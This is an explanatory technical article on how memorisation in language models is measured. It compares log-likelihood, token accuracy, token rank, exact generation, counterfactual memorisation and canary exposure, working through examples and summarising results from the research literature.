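# Sequence log-likelihood, token accuracy and token rank as measures of memorisation in language models

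## How a language model scores a text it was trained on

A language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next word is. Developers train these models on very large collections of text. Given the opening of a passage from its training data, a model sometimes continues with the rest word for word, which researchers call memorisation. This raises privacy concerns when the passage contains somebody's phone number, and copyright concerns when it comes from a novel. Memorisation also interests people who study training itself and want to know how one document among many millions affects a model.

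Researchers measure memorisation by scoring a model on a text from its training data. The score can be the probability the model gives the text, the share of positions where its most probable next word is correct, or the rank of the correct word among all candidates. A stricter test is whether the model reproduces the text exactly. All these measures come from the same predictions, but they can give conflicting results for the same model and text.

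### From tokens to probabilities

A model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of, for example, 32,000 entries. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens. Tokenizers differ between model families, so the same sentence can be four tokens long for one model and six for another. The number of words per token also depends on the text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) equates 50 tokens with roughly 37 words. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports only 25 words per 50 tokens in the training data of GPT-Neo, an open model family. That data includes computer code as well as prose.

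For each position in a text, the model outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities sum to one. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, which is the model's prediction for that position. The true token is the one that comes next in the text.

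Write $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. The probability of a whole text of $N$ tokens is then a product:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a text gets longer. Fifty tokens with a probability of 90% each have a joint probability of about 0.5%, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Researchers therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, because the sums are numerically more stable. If they use natural logarithms, the sum is measured in nats.

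Each factor in the product is conditioned on the true preceding tokens, even where the model would have predicted different ones. This is called teacher forcing. A wrong prediction of the third token does not affect the prediction of the fourth, because the model is given the true third token. Training also uses teacher forcing. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) gives the usual objective as minimising the negative log-probabilities of the true tokens, each given the true tokens before it. A teacher-forced log-probability on a training text is therefore the same quantity that training acted on, apart from its sign.

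Scoring a text takes a single pass through the network. The researcher feeds in the complete text and gets a next-token distribution at every position. Each distribution predicts the token at the following position, so the researcher shifts the text by one place and looks up the true token in each distribution, as *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026) explains. In "the orange cat", an example from Cooper and colleagues' study of books, the distribution after "the" gives the probability of "orange", and the distribution after "orange" gives that of "cat". They found that this takes less running time than having the model write the text out. The researcher can also choose the score after the pass. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026), for example, records the true token's rank, its log-probability and the model's top choice from one teacher-forced pass.

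### One sentence, three scores

This example uses the sentence "Our landlord collects teapots" and treats each word as one token. A start marker precedes the first word so that the model has something to predict it from. The probabilities are invented.

| Context | Most probable token | True token | Rank of true token | Log-probability of true token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | The, 0.10 | Our, 0.02 | 8 | −3.91 |
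| Our | team, 0.15 | landlord, 0.10 | 3 | −2.30 |
| Our landlord | collects, 0.50 | collects, 0.50 | 1 | −0.69 |
| Our landlord collects | rent, 0.60 | teapots, 0.25 | 2 | −1.39 |

Sequence log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of the true tokens. Here it is −8.29 nats, which means the whole sentence has a probability of one in 4,000. Token accuracy is the share of positions at which the true token is the model's most probable one, here one in four. Token rank is the true token's place in a list of all tokens ordered from most to least probable, starting at 1. The average rank of the true tokens in this sentence is 3.5.

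### Letting the model write

Under teacher forcing, the model does not generate text. Generation requires a decoding method, which is a rule for picking one token from each next-token distribution. Each picked token is added to the context for the next prediction, so it affects everything generated after it, whether or not it matches the original text.

To test memorisation, researchers usually split a training text into a prefix, which they give the model as a prompt, and a suffix, which they score the model on. For example, the prefix might be "Our landlord" and the suffix "collects teapots". Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would write "collects rent" and miss the suffix by one word. Running it again would give the same output because the method involves no randomness.

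Sampling instead draws each token at random according to its probability. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe two common ways of adjusting the draw. Temperature, written $T$, divides every logit before the softmax. With $y(v)$ for the logit of token $v$, the probability of drawing $v$ becomes

$$p_T(v)=\frac{e^{y(v)/T}}{\sum_{u} e^{y(u)/T}}$$

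where the sum runs over the vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution alone, higher values flatten it, and values near 0 approach greedy decoding. In the example "rent" is 2.4 times as probable as "teapots"; at a temperature of 0.5 it would be 5.8 times as probable, and at a temperature of 2 only 1.5 times. The order of the tokens stays the same throughout. Top-*k* sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, sets all others to zero and rescales what is left. With *k* = 2, "teapots" would rise from 0.25 to about 0.29.

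The generation probability is the chance that one sampled continuation of the prefix equals the suffix exactly. For plain sampling in the example, it is 0.50 × 0.25, or one in eight. One can compute it without sampling, because a continuation matches the suffix only if every token is the true one, and teacher forcing supplies the true preceding tokens as context at each step. For top-*k* sampling, one applies the cut-off to each distribution before looking up the true token's probability. If any true token falls outside the top *k*, the generation probability is zero, however well the model predicts the other tokens.

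The standard test for memorisation uses greedy decoding. In the definition of Carlini and colleagues, a string is extractable with *k* tokens of context if it follows some *k*-token prefix in the training data and the model, prompted with that prefix, produces the string greedily. In their example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable if the model produces it when prompted with the first four words. They fixed the suffix at 50 tokens and tried prefixes of up to 450. A 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix are now the usual choice, though some researchers use 32 and 32. Papers mostly call this test discoverable extraction. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the standard metric both in research and in the reports that accompany new models. A more literal name is exact generation,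 because the model passes only if it reproduces the whole suffix without error.

A single token can determine whether a model reproduces a training text exactly. Hayes and colleagues give an example from Pythia 12B, an open model with public training data. Under teacher forcing, 49 of the 50 true tokens in the suffix had rank 1, and the 37th had rank 2. Greedy decoding chose the rank-1 token at that point instead, diverged from the training text and failed the test. Top-*k* sampling with *k* = 40 would have produced the entire suffix with a probability of 16.2%, about once in six attempts. The model therefore failed the exact-generation test despite a token accuracy of 98% and a generation probability that anyone worried about leaks would call high.

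Comparing whole models by their teacher-forced scores can also give a different result from comparing the text they generate. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) compares four models on human-written responses. Among the small models, the two with the largest gap in likelihood were indistinguishable on two measures of how closely their greedy output resembled the reference. The comparison used one test set and did not test memorisation, but the mechanism is general, because a model can give a text high probability and still not generate it.

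### Two questions under one name

Memorisation can mean that a model would output a text, or that training on the text changed how the model predicts it. Exact generation tests for the first. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, includes definitions of both kinds, some that match strings and some that compare losses.

The answers can differ in either direction. A model trained on thousands of nearly identical stock-market notices will predict the next one well, and might reproduce long stretches of it, even if that notice was not in its training data. Conversely, training on the landlord sentence may have made "teapots" far more probable, while greedy decoding still produces "rent".

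Cooper draws a related distinction between memorisation, which concerns what the model's weights store, and extraction, which concerns its outputs. Extraction means prompting a model to output training text it has memorised, so only memorised text can be extracted, but a model may store a text that nobody manages to extract. Storing a text also differs slightly from the effect of training on one text. A famous speech that occurs in thousands of training documents may well be stored in the weights, yet deleting one of those documents would hardly change the model's predictions.

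The effect of training on a text has a precise definition. Counterfactual memorisation is the difference between a model's score on a sequence and the score it would have had without training on that sequence. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, state it as a difference of two averages:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

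Here $S$ is a random subset of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it, and $M$ is the score. The left-hand average is over subsets that contain the text $x$, and the right-hand average is over subsets that do not. Zhang and colleagues used token accuracy for $M$. In a collection of news articles, the difference between the two averages was 0.58 for a soup recipe, meaning that token accuracy on the recipe was 58 percentage points higher for models trained on it than for models trained without it. The difference was 0.04 for a templated notice about new stock options, which was one of many near-copies.

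*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) defines the same difference for a single model at a given point in its training, instead of averaging over many models. The subtracted term is then the score that model would have given the text if it had not trained on it. Researchers cannot observe this score, so they have to estimate it.

Neither definition requires a particular score. Lesci and colleagues call the score a performance function and leave the choice open; they use sequence log-likelihood for their main results and repeat the analysis with token accuracy and average token rank. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) uses the change in loss. Exact generation can also serve as the score, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lesci and colleagues argue that anyone who reads a success as memorisation is tacitly assuming that the model would have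 scored 0 if it had not been trained on the text. They find this assumption reasonable for long, complex strings but doubtful for short or simple ones.

The choice of score affects the result, as the landlord sentence shows. Suppose a model trained without the sentence would have given "teapots" a probability of 0.001 and rank 60, with "rent" still ranked first and the other three positions unchanged. Measured by log-likelihood, counterfactual memorisation is then 5.5 nats. The average rank improves from 18 to 3.5, so the difference is negative, because a lower rank is better. The generation probability of "collects teapots" rises from one in 2,000 to one in eight. Token accuracy is one in four with or without the sentence in training, and greedy decoding writes "rent" both times, so counterfactual memorisation is zero by either of those scores.

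## Token accuracy and exact generation

To compute token accuracy, a researcher turns the model's predictions into a list of hits and misses. Take a training text with a prefix $c$ and a suffix $y_1,\dots,y_n$. Under teacher forcing, position $t$ of the suffix is a hit if the true token is the most probable one:

$$h_t=\mathbf{1}\Big[\,y_t=\arg\max_{v}\;p(v\mid c,\,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $h_t$ is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Token accuracy is the mean:

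$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}h_t$$

Exact generation depends on the same list. Greedy decoding reproduces the suffix without error if and only if every position is a hit.

For the proof, suppose first that every position is a hit. Greedy decoding starts from the prefix and takes the most probable token, which is $y_1$. Its context is now the prefix plus $y_1$, exactly what teacher forcing supplies at the second position, so it takes $y_2$, and so on to the end. Now suppose instead that greedy decoding has reproduced the suffix. Then the context at every step consisted of the prefix and true tokens, and the token it took was both the most probable one and the true one, so every position is a hit. (If two tokens tie for first place, both procedures have to break the tie the same way.)

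With 1 for success and 0 for failure, exact generation is therefore the product of the hits:

$$E=\prod_{t=1}^{n}h_t$$

A single teacher-forced pass is therefore enough to test for exact generation. $E$ is also a generation probability because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, greedy decoding gives one continuation a probability of 1 and every other continuation a probability of 0.

Average token accuracy barely constrains how many suffixes a model reproduces exactly, because exact reproduction requires every token in a suffix to be correct. Suppose a model has an average token accuracy of 98% over many 50-token suffixes, which is an average of one miss per suffix. If every suffix contains exactly one miss, the model reproduces none of them. If all the misses fall in 2% of the suffixes, which the model gets entirely wrong, it reproduces the other 98%.

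### Matches in the model's own continuation

Some researchers count matching tokens in text the model has generated. The result resembles token accuracy, but the model predicts each token from a context that includes any earlier errors it made.

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) gave the Pythia models the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and had them generate the next 32 greedily. Their memorization score is the share of those 32 generated tokens that matched the true token at the same position.

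Two of their invented examples show that an error can leave later tokens unaffected or shift them out of position. In the first, the true text says that a patient called Jane Doe lives in the United States, and the model generates "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom". Three of the ten tokens are wrong and the rest still match, so the score is 0.7. In the second, the true continuation is "Billy Bob. They are on trial for tax fraud", and the model generates "Billy Bob. Are they really on trial for tax". This scores only 0.3, because the words "on trial for tax" come one place late and all four count as misses. Under teacher forcing, the model would have been given the true text after its first error and might have predicted every remaining token correctly.

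Teacher forcing and free generation give the model the same context for every token up to and including the first error, so their results can differ only after that point. A suffix with a perfect score on one therefore has a perfect score on both. If a 50-token suffix has a single teacher-forced error, at the third token, its token accuracy is 98%, but the model's own continuation could match anywhere from 4% to 98% of the suffix.

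Biderman and colleagues assumed that a model has a fixed chance of getting each further token right, so they expected their scores to follow a roughly exponential distribution. For Pythia-12B, they instead found a large spike at a score of 1, meaning that the model reproduced all 32 tokens, for 1.62% of sequences. They infer that a typical memorised sequence runs well past 32 tokens. The scoring method may partly explain why fewer sequences score just below 1, since one early wrong token in a suffix often leads to many later mismatches.

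Teacher forcing can overestimate what a model would reproduce, so *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it only as a quick first screen for memorised passages. The candidates then go through a second test in which the model generates 20 tokens greedily from the prefix alone.

Work on unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget particular data, shows a larger gap. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) tests models on canaries, strings planted so that researchers can check for them later. After unlearning, the rate at which a Qwen-7B model produced its canaries under greedy decoding fell from 1.00 to 0.60, while teacher-forced accuracy on the same strings was still 0.96, or 0.90 with nothing placed before the canary. In a second run, the greedy rate was 0.68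 and teacher-forced accuracy was at least 0.997. The generated text alone would suggest that unlearning had removed much of the memory. However, teacher-forced accuracy does not directly measure recall either, because the test supplied the first six tokens of each canary and had no control with shuffled or mismatched openings.

### First errors and last errors

Another way to score a continuation is to count the tokens that match the training text before the first mismatch. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-Neo 125M, using greedy decoding and prompting it with the first 50 tokens of 13,450 paragraphs from its training data. The model reached the maximum score of 50 for 442 paragraphs and scored between 0 and 10 for 12,422. Only 586 fell in between, so the choice of threshold for calling a paragraph memorised made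 little difference for this model and sample.

They also showed that a single token can have a large effect. In one memorised paragraph, replacing the word "email" in the prefix with a random token lowered the count by 45, although "email" was about 20 tokens before the generated part. However, a random token is a harsher disturbance than a plausible mistake by the model, and memorised paragraphs were on average harder to disrupt than others.

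*Parameter-efficient neural computing with programmable photonic meshes* (2026), a paper on computing with light, reports the share of matching tokens and the position of the first error. It reports both because the share alone cannot distinguish a few isolated errors from one early error followed by a long wrong continuation.

The position of the last error also determines extraction strength, which researchers often report when they test unlearning. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) defines extraction strength as one minus the fraction of an answer that one has to supply before the model completes the rest greedily. By the equivalence above, the model completes the rest correctly once the supplied part includes the last error. If that error is at position $L$ of $n$, extraction strength is therefore $1-L/n$.

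All these scores can be computed from the teacher-forced list, but they rank the same suffixes differently. Each suffix below has ten tokens and two misses.

| Positions of the misses | Token accuracy | Tokens matched before first error | Extraction strength | Exact generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 80% | 0 | 0.8 | no |
| 5 and 6 | 80% | 4 | 0.4 | no |
| 9 and 10 | 80% | 8 | 0 | no |
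| 1 and 10 | 80% | 0 | 0 | no |

*Learning What to Forget* (2026) criticises extraction strength because a response that matches the answer in every token but the last scores zero, the same as one that is wrong from the start. Exact generation has this weakness too.

### Following memorisation through training

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) made token accuracy a common measure of memorisation with *Memorization Without Overfitting*. To track memorisation during training, they needed a score they could compute repeatedly. They count a context as memorised if the model's most likely next token is correct, so a dataset's score is the model's token accuracy on it.

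They called it "exact memorization", which is easy to confuse with exact generation. Unlearning research still uses the name. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* defines it as they did, with the true preceding tokens given. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning methods, describes it as the proportion of matching tokens in the model's response, which seems closer to the score of Biderman and colleagues. A reported exact memorisation of 0.9 is therefore an accuracy, and a model with that score may be unable to reproduce any passage exactly.

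Tirumala and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They used two datasets, WikiText-103, which has about 103 million tokens, and the 39-billion-token corpus used to train an earlier model called RoBERTa. On WikiText-103, they counted how many passes through the data a model needed to reach accuracy thresholds from 0.4 to 0.95. Larger models generally needed fewer passes. The RoBERTa corpus was too big for repeated passes, so they measured accuracy on each batch just after the model had trained on it. Larger models again reached the thresholds sooner.

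The threshold affects the comparison. Early in training on WikiText-103, the smaller models were ahead, but the larger ones later overtook them. For masked language models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, the same study found that larger models were consistently faster only at thresholds above roughly 0.6 to 0.7.

Because the score counts correct predictions token by token, the researchers could also break it down by part of speech. A model with 355 million parameters memorised nouns, proper nouns and numerals noticeably faster than verbs and adjectives. The researchers point out that sensitive information tends to consist of the kinds of words the model memorised faster.

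To study forgetting, they trained each model once on the WikiText-103 validation set, which it had not seen before, and then resumed normal training. Accuracy on this text dropped quickly at first and then levelled off at what they called the forgetting baseline. This baseline was higher in larger models, which they interpreted as larger models forgetting less.

That interpretation is open to doubt, because larger models also predict more tokens correctly in unseen text, and the score does not separate this ability from memory of the text. Training on the validation set several times raised the baseline by an amount on the order of one percentage point. Much of the baseline may therefore be ordinary prediction.

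The argument that a memorised context is extractable by definition holds only for the next token, where accuracy and exact generation are the same. A model that predicts 90% of single tokens correctly may be unable to generate 50 correct tokens in a row.

### Counting the wrong first guesses

In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri (2026) use the term *k*/*n*-correction when $k$ of the $n$ true tokens in a suffix are not the model's top prediction. They describe $k$ as the number of errors in greedy decoding, but in their experiments they supply the true preceding tokens at every step, so $k/n$ is one minus token accuracy and $k=0$ means exact generation.

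They tested Pythia-6.9B on 1,000 sequences from each of seven parts of the Pile, the Pythia models' training dataset. The suffix was the last ten tokens of each sequence, and the prefix was everything before it, always more than 100 tokens. On average, 10.5% of the suffixes had no misses, and 18.7% had one or two. The table gives the average and the results for five of the seven parts. The accuracy column is calculated from their counts of misses.

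| Part of the Pile | No miss | 1 or 2 misses | 3 to 5 misses | 6 or more misses | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (code) | 44.2% | 29.8% | 20.6% | 5.4% | 84% |
| DM Mathematics | 4.8% | 31.5% | 54.8% | 8.9% | 68% |
| Wikipedia | 13.6% | 26.5% | 38.6% | 21.3% | 66% |
| PubMed Central | 1.3% | 12.3% | 56.9% | 29.5% | 55% |
| HackerNews | 2.7% | 5.8% | 44.0% | 47.5% | 48% |
| Average of all seven | 10.5% | 18.7% | 44.7% | 26.1% | 61% |

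The average depends heavily on code. Without GitHub, the share of suffixes with no miss would be 4.9%.

Token accuracy and exact generation give different rankings of which texts the model has memorised best. Accuracy is slightly higher on the mathematics problems than on Wikipedia, but the model reproduces almost three times as many Wikipedia suffixes exactly. PubMed Central and HackerNews also rank in opposite orders on the two measures. The model predicts every token correctly in some Wikipedia suffixes and does poorly on others, while on the mathematics problems it tends to miss a few tokens in each suffix.

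In the GitHub row, the model gets all ten tokens right in 44% of suffixes. If each token had an independent 84% chance of being a hit, this would happen in only about 18%. The actual figure is higher because the misses are concentrated in some suffixes, which leaves more suffixes with none.

Chen and Shokri call every suffix with at least one miss partially memorised, which covers 89.5% of the total. That label is too generous, because it includes suffixes with nine misses out of ten and $k$ doesn't measure how many hits the model would have managed without training on the text. Even a match on all ten tokens, which the other 10.5% have, is weak evidence of memorisation when the tokens are easy to guess. The count is more useful for separating near-misses, which the model may well generate under sampling, from suffixes where it gets few tokens right.

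### What token accuracy misses

Token accuracy changes only when the most probable token changes. A true token with a probability above 0.5 is always a hit. Below that, it is a hit only if no other token has a higher probability, so 0.10 can be enough, but 0.49 is a miss if another token has 0.51. Accuracy therefore did not change in the landlord sentence, where "teapots" gained probability without overtaking "rent". Overtaking it would have changed "teapots" from a miss to a hit. Lesci and colleagues call these changes "hard" transitions and rank token accuracy as the coarsest of the three scores they compared on the Pythia models.

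Token accuracy can also miss forgetting. In the forgetting experiment of Tirumala and colleagues, a model with 1.3 billion parameters kept a steady accuracy on the validation text while its perplexity continued to rise. Perplexity rises when the average log-probability of the true tokens falls, so the model was still forgetting the text. Tirumala and colleagues conclude that it was becoming less confident in predictions it still got right, and they acknowledge that their definition of memorisation ignores confidence. The true tokens it already failed to predict might also have become less probable, and accuracy cannot distinguish between these explanations.

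Token accuracy also counts easy tokens as much as hard ones, such as a rare surname. Any fluent model will predict the second half of a common word, or the "of" after "because" in many sentences, whether or not it has trained on the text. *MEOW* (2024), a paper on unlearning, reports that accuracy was clustered near 1 on text a model had learned and was still high on text it had not, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

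To correct for tokens that a model can guess without memorisation, *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) measures accuracy on famous books and subtracts the average accuracy on obscure works, which the model is unlikely to have seen often enough to memorise. The paper calls the difference "lifted accuracy". A famous book will still score too high if it is easier to predict than the obscure works.

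Token accuracy also doesn't show where the misses fall. A model that misses 43 tokens of a 430-token text, about the average length in the WikiText-103 experiments, has an accuracy of 90%. It can generate at most nine correct tokens in a row if every tenth token is a miss, but 337 from a 50-token prefix if all the misses come at the end. Tirumala and colleagues found that their models' unbroken runs of correct tokens grew longer during training but stayed far below 430 tokens, even when accuracy was high. Some tokens in the middle of the texts always remained unlearned.

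For privacy, which tokens a model gets wrong can matter more than how many. Suppose a 50-token letter contains a ten-token account number. A model has an accuracy of 80% whether it gets only the account number wrong or predicts the account number correctly and gets ten other tokens wrong.

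## Token rank

Token accuracy treats a true token in second place the same as one in 20,000th place. Token rank distinguishes them. Under teacher forcing, the rank of the true token at position $t$ is one more than the number of tokens with a higher probability:

$$r_t=1+\big|\{v:\;p(v\mid x_{<t})>p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\}\big|$$

To score a whole text, Lesci and colleagues average the ranks over its positions:

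$$\bar r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}r_t$$

The best possible average rank is 1 and the worst is the size of the vocabulary. Since lower is better, a negative correlation between average rank and either log-likelihood or token accuracy means that the two measures agree.

Token accuracy is the share of true tokens that have rank 1. A looser cut-off, such as the top ten, also gives credit for near misses. Greedy decoding can reproduce a suffix if and only if the largest token rank in it is 1, and top-*k* sampling can if and only if that rank is at most *k*.

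### What a rank says about probability

Suppose the true token has rank $r$ and probability $p$. The $r-1$ tokens ahead of it each have a probability above $p$, so the first $r$ tokens together have a probability of at least $rp$. All probabilities sum to 1, which gives

$$p\le\frac{1}{r}$$

A token at rank 100 has a probability of at most 1%. More generally, a token with probability $p$ has a rank of at most $1/p$, so a token with a probability above one half must rank first.

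A good rank guarantees little about a token's probability. A token at rank 2 can have a probability of 0.49 or one in a billion, depending on the top token's probability. Only rank 1 implies a minimum, because the most probable token must have at least the average probability, which is one in 32,000 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Taking logarithms and averaging over a text turns the bound into a relation between two scores:

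$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln r_t\;\le\;-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

For the landlord sentence, with ranks 8, 3, 1 and 2, the left side is 0.97 and the right side is 2.07. A text with a high log-likelihood per token cannot have many badly ranked tokens, but its log-likelihood can be low even if all its tokens rank well.

Claude Shannon used a similar argument in 1950 to estimate the entropy of English, the average information per letter. In one experiment, described by Mahoney of the Florida Institute of Technology, a person saw the previous 100 characters of a book and guessed the next one until they got it right. The number of guesses is the true letter's rank in that person's ordering of letters from most to least likely. Shannon proved that the share of letters guessed correctly on each attempt sets upper and lower limits on the entropy.

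*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects to treating a model's ranking as equivalent to this game. If a model's task is to predict the right answer rather than to estimate probabilities, only its top choice is reliable. The objection is weaker for a model that has only had ordinary training, which rewards accurate probabilities for every token, than for one that developers have also tuned to give good answers.

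In practice, probability follows rank more closely than the bound requires. *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026) found that Llama 3.1's next-token probabilities fell roughly as a power of rank from rank 6 to about rank 100,000. On Wikipedia articles the exponent was around 1.8, so doubling the rank divided the probability by about 3.5. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) describes the same pattern in the logits, which fall roughly linearly with the logarithm of rank among the top tokens. Log-rank is therefore a fair substitute for log-probability within a single distribution, but it is less reliable between distributions because the same rank can have very different probabilities in two contexts.

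Rank can also change while the true token's probability stays the same. Suppose a text names a lighthouse keeper, and the model gives the true surname a probability of 0.05 and ten other surnames 0.06 each. The true surname has rank 11. Training on other texts then shifts nearly all of the combined 0.60 to one of those ten. The true surname moves up to rank 2 with its probability still at 0.05. If its probability later rises to 0.35 as lower-ranked tokens lose probability, its log-probability rises by 1.9 nats but its rank remains 2.

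Once a token ranks first, its rank cannot improve, even if its probability goes from 0.51 to 0.99. Average rank is therefore least informative about the texts a model has memorised best. Its one advantage over log-likelihood is that it stays the same when a model becomes uniformly more or less confident, because temperature does not affect the order of the tokens.

### How a few tokens dominate the average

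Ranks can be very large in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose the true tokens in a ten-token text have ranks 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10, 40 and 12,000, where the last is a rare surname. The average rank is 1,207, and the surname contributes 1,200 of it.

Training might teach the model the other nine tokens perfectly and leave the surname at rank 12,000. It might instead move only the surname, from rank 12,000 to 9,000, which would make the model hardly more likely ever to write it.

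| Score | Before training | Nine tokens learned | Surname moves to 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 1,207 | 1,201 | 907 |
| Median rank | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Mean log-rank | 2.04 | 0.94 | 2.01 |
| Share in the top 10 | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Token accuracy | 30% | 90% | 30% |

Average rank improves about fifty times as much in the second case as in the first. The other four scores all favour the first.

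The power law suggests that real text has the same problem. Suppose probability fell with an exponent of 1.8 from rank 1 to rank 100,000, and true tokens appeared as often as the model predicted. Tokens beyond rank 1,000 would then make up about 0.3% of the text but account for two thirds of its average rank. Lesci and colleagues scored Pythia training sequences of about 2,000 tokens, in which a single token at rank 20,000 adds about ten to the average. Averaging over many sequences makes the result more stable, but the rarest and worst-predicted tokens still have the most weight.

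The alternatives in the table also have weaknesses. The median stays at 1 once a model predicts more than half of the tokens correctly. In Chen and Shokri's experiment, Pythia-6.9B's token accuracy averaged 61%, so its median rank over all the suffixes would have been 1. The share in the top *k* is not skewed by very large ranks, but it changes only when a token crosses the cut-off, and researchers have to choose *k*.

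Mean log-rank depends on proportional changes in rank, so a change from 12,000 to 9,000 affects it as much as a change from 4 to 3. This fits the power law, under which equal ratios of rank correspond to equal changes in log-probability. Mean log-rank seems the best single summary of the ranks, although anyone who can compute it from a model's output probabilities could use the log-probabilities directly.

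### Finding tokens that are hard to guess

Rank can also help researchers choose which tokens to test. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) tested whether commercial models such as GPT-4 had memorised particular passages. They had no access to the models' probabilities, so they hid one word at a time and asked the model to fill it in. A correct answer is evidence of memorisation only if the word is hard to guess from the surrounding text.

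Information-guided probes use BERT, a small model with 110 million parameters, as a reference to choose which tokens to hide. They hide a token if BERT gives more than 2,000 other tokens a higher probability in that position. Rank here is the number of more probable tokens, so ranks start at 0. One hidden token was "Silmarils" in "That light lives now in the Silmarils alone". At most ten tokens are tested per passage, and a passage of fiction counts as memorised if the model being tested restores at least two.

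They also tried picking tokens with a log-probability below −12. The two rules differ when one candidate is nearly certain, because the second-ranked token then has a low probability despite its high rank.

The main test used 8,000 book excerpts, about half from popular books and half from books published after the models' training data ended. The table gives each method's precision, the share of flagged excerpts that came from the popular books. Guessing would give about 50%.

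| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens picked by rank | 82.6% | 73.5% | 64.4% |
| Tokens picked by probability | 81.9% | 75.8% | 64.9% |
| Characters' names | 82.2% | 83.1% | 75.8% |
| Comparing the model's continuation with the original | 56.8% | 53.3% | 53.2% |

Picking tokens by rank or by probability works almost equally well here. However, the probes missed many excerpts from the popular books. With tokens picked by rank, they flagged 64% of these excerpts for GPT-4 but only 7% for Llama-2-70B.

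Rank did worse than probability in a more controlled experiment, in which Ravichander and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on a set of exam questions. This training raised the share of hidden words the model restored from 12% to 66% when the words were picked by rank, and from 17% to 90% when they were picked by probability. The experiment is also stronger evidence that the probes detect memorisation than the comparison of books, because the two groups of books differ in age and fame as well as in whether the models had trained on them. BERT may also have trained on a passage, which would distort its ranks.

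When a model's own probabilities are available, rank from a reference model is a poor substitute for them. For Llama-2-70B, a score based on the least probable 5% of tokens had a precision of 99.5%, and Ravichander and colleagues recommend such methods wherever possible. For membership inference, *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) also selects the tokens that are least probable under the model being tested, then looks up their probabilities in a reference model.

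### Ranking a whole sequence

Token rank compares the candidates for one position. Researchers can also rank a complete sequence among alternative sequences, and a sequence can rank first even if some of its tokens do not.

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) measured the rank of canaries, which are strings planted in the training data. They drew nine digits at random, added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news, and trained a model on it to predict one character at a time. When they sorted all one billion possible numbers by sequence log-likelihood, the planted number came first. The second-ranked number differed from it by one digit and was about one fifteenth as probable.

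The canary had a sequence rank of 1, but greedy decoding would not have produced it. After "The random number is", the model's most probable digit was 0, while the canary starts with 2, so the canary's first digit had a token rank of 2 or worse. A sequence can start with a less probable digit and still be the most probable overall if its later digits are probable enough to compensate.

Carlini and colleagues turned the sequence rank into a score called exposure. If $\mathcal R$ is the set of possible canaries, then

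$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|\mathcal R|-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

The canary above has rank 1 among $10^9$ candidates, so its exposure is $\log_2 10^9\approx 29.9$, the highest possible value. At rank 1,000 its exposure would be 19.9, and in last place it would be 0. Halving the rank adds 1 to the exposure. The formula comes from counting guesses. Someone who tries the candidates from most to least probable finds the canary after as many guesses as its rank, whereas guessing at random would take half a billion attempts on average.

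The same exposure corresponds to different ranks in sets of different sizes. The canaries in *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) are four-digit codes, so the maximum exposure is $\log_2 10{,}000\approx 13.3$. That exposure corresponds to rank 1 among these codes, but only to about rank 100,000 among the billion numbers of the earlier experiment.

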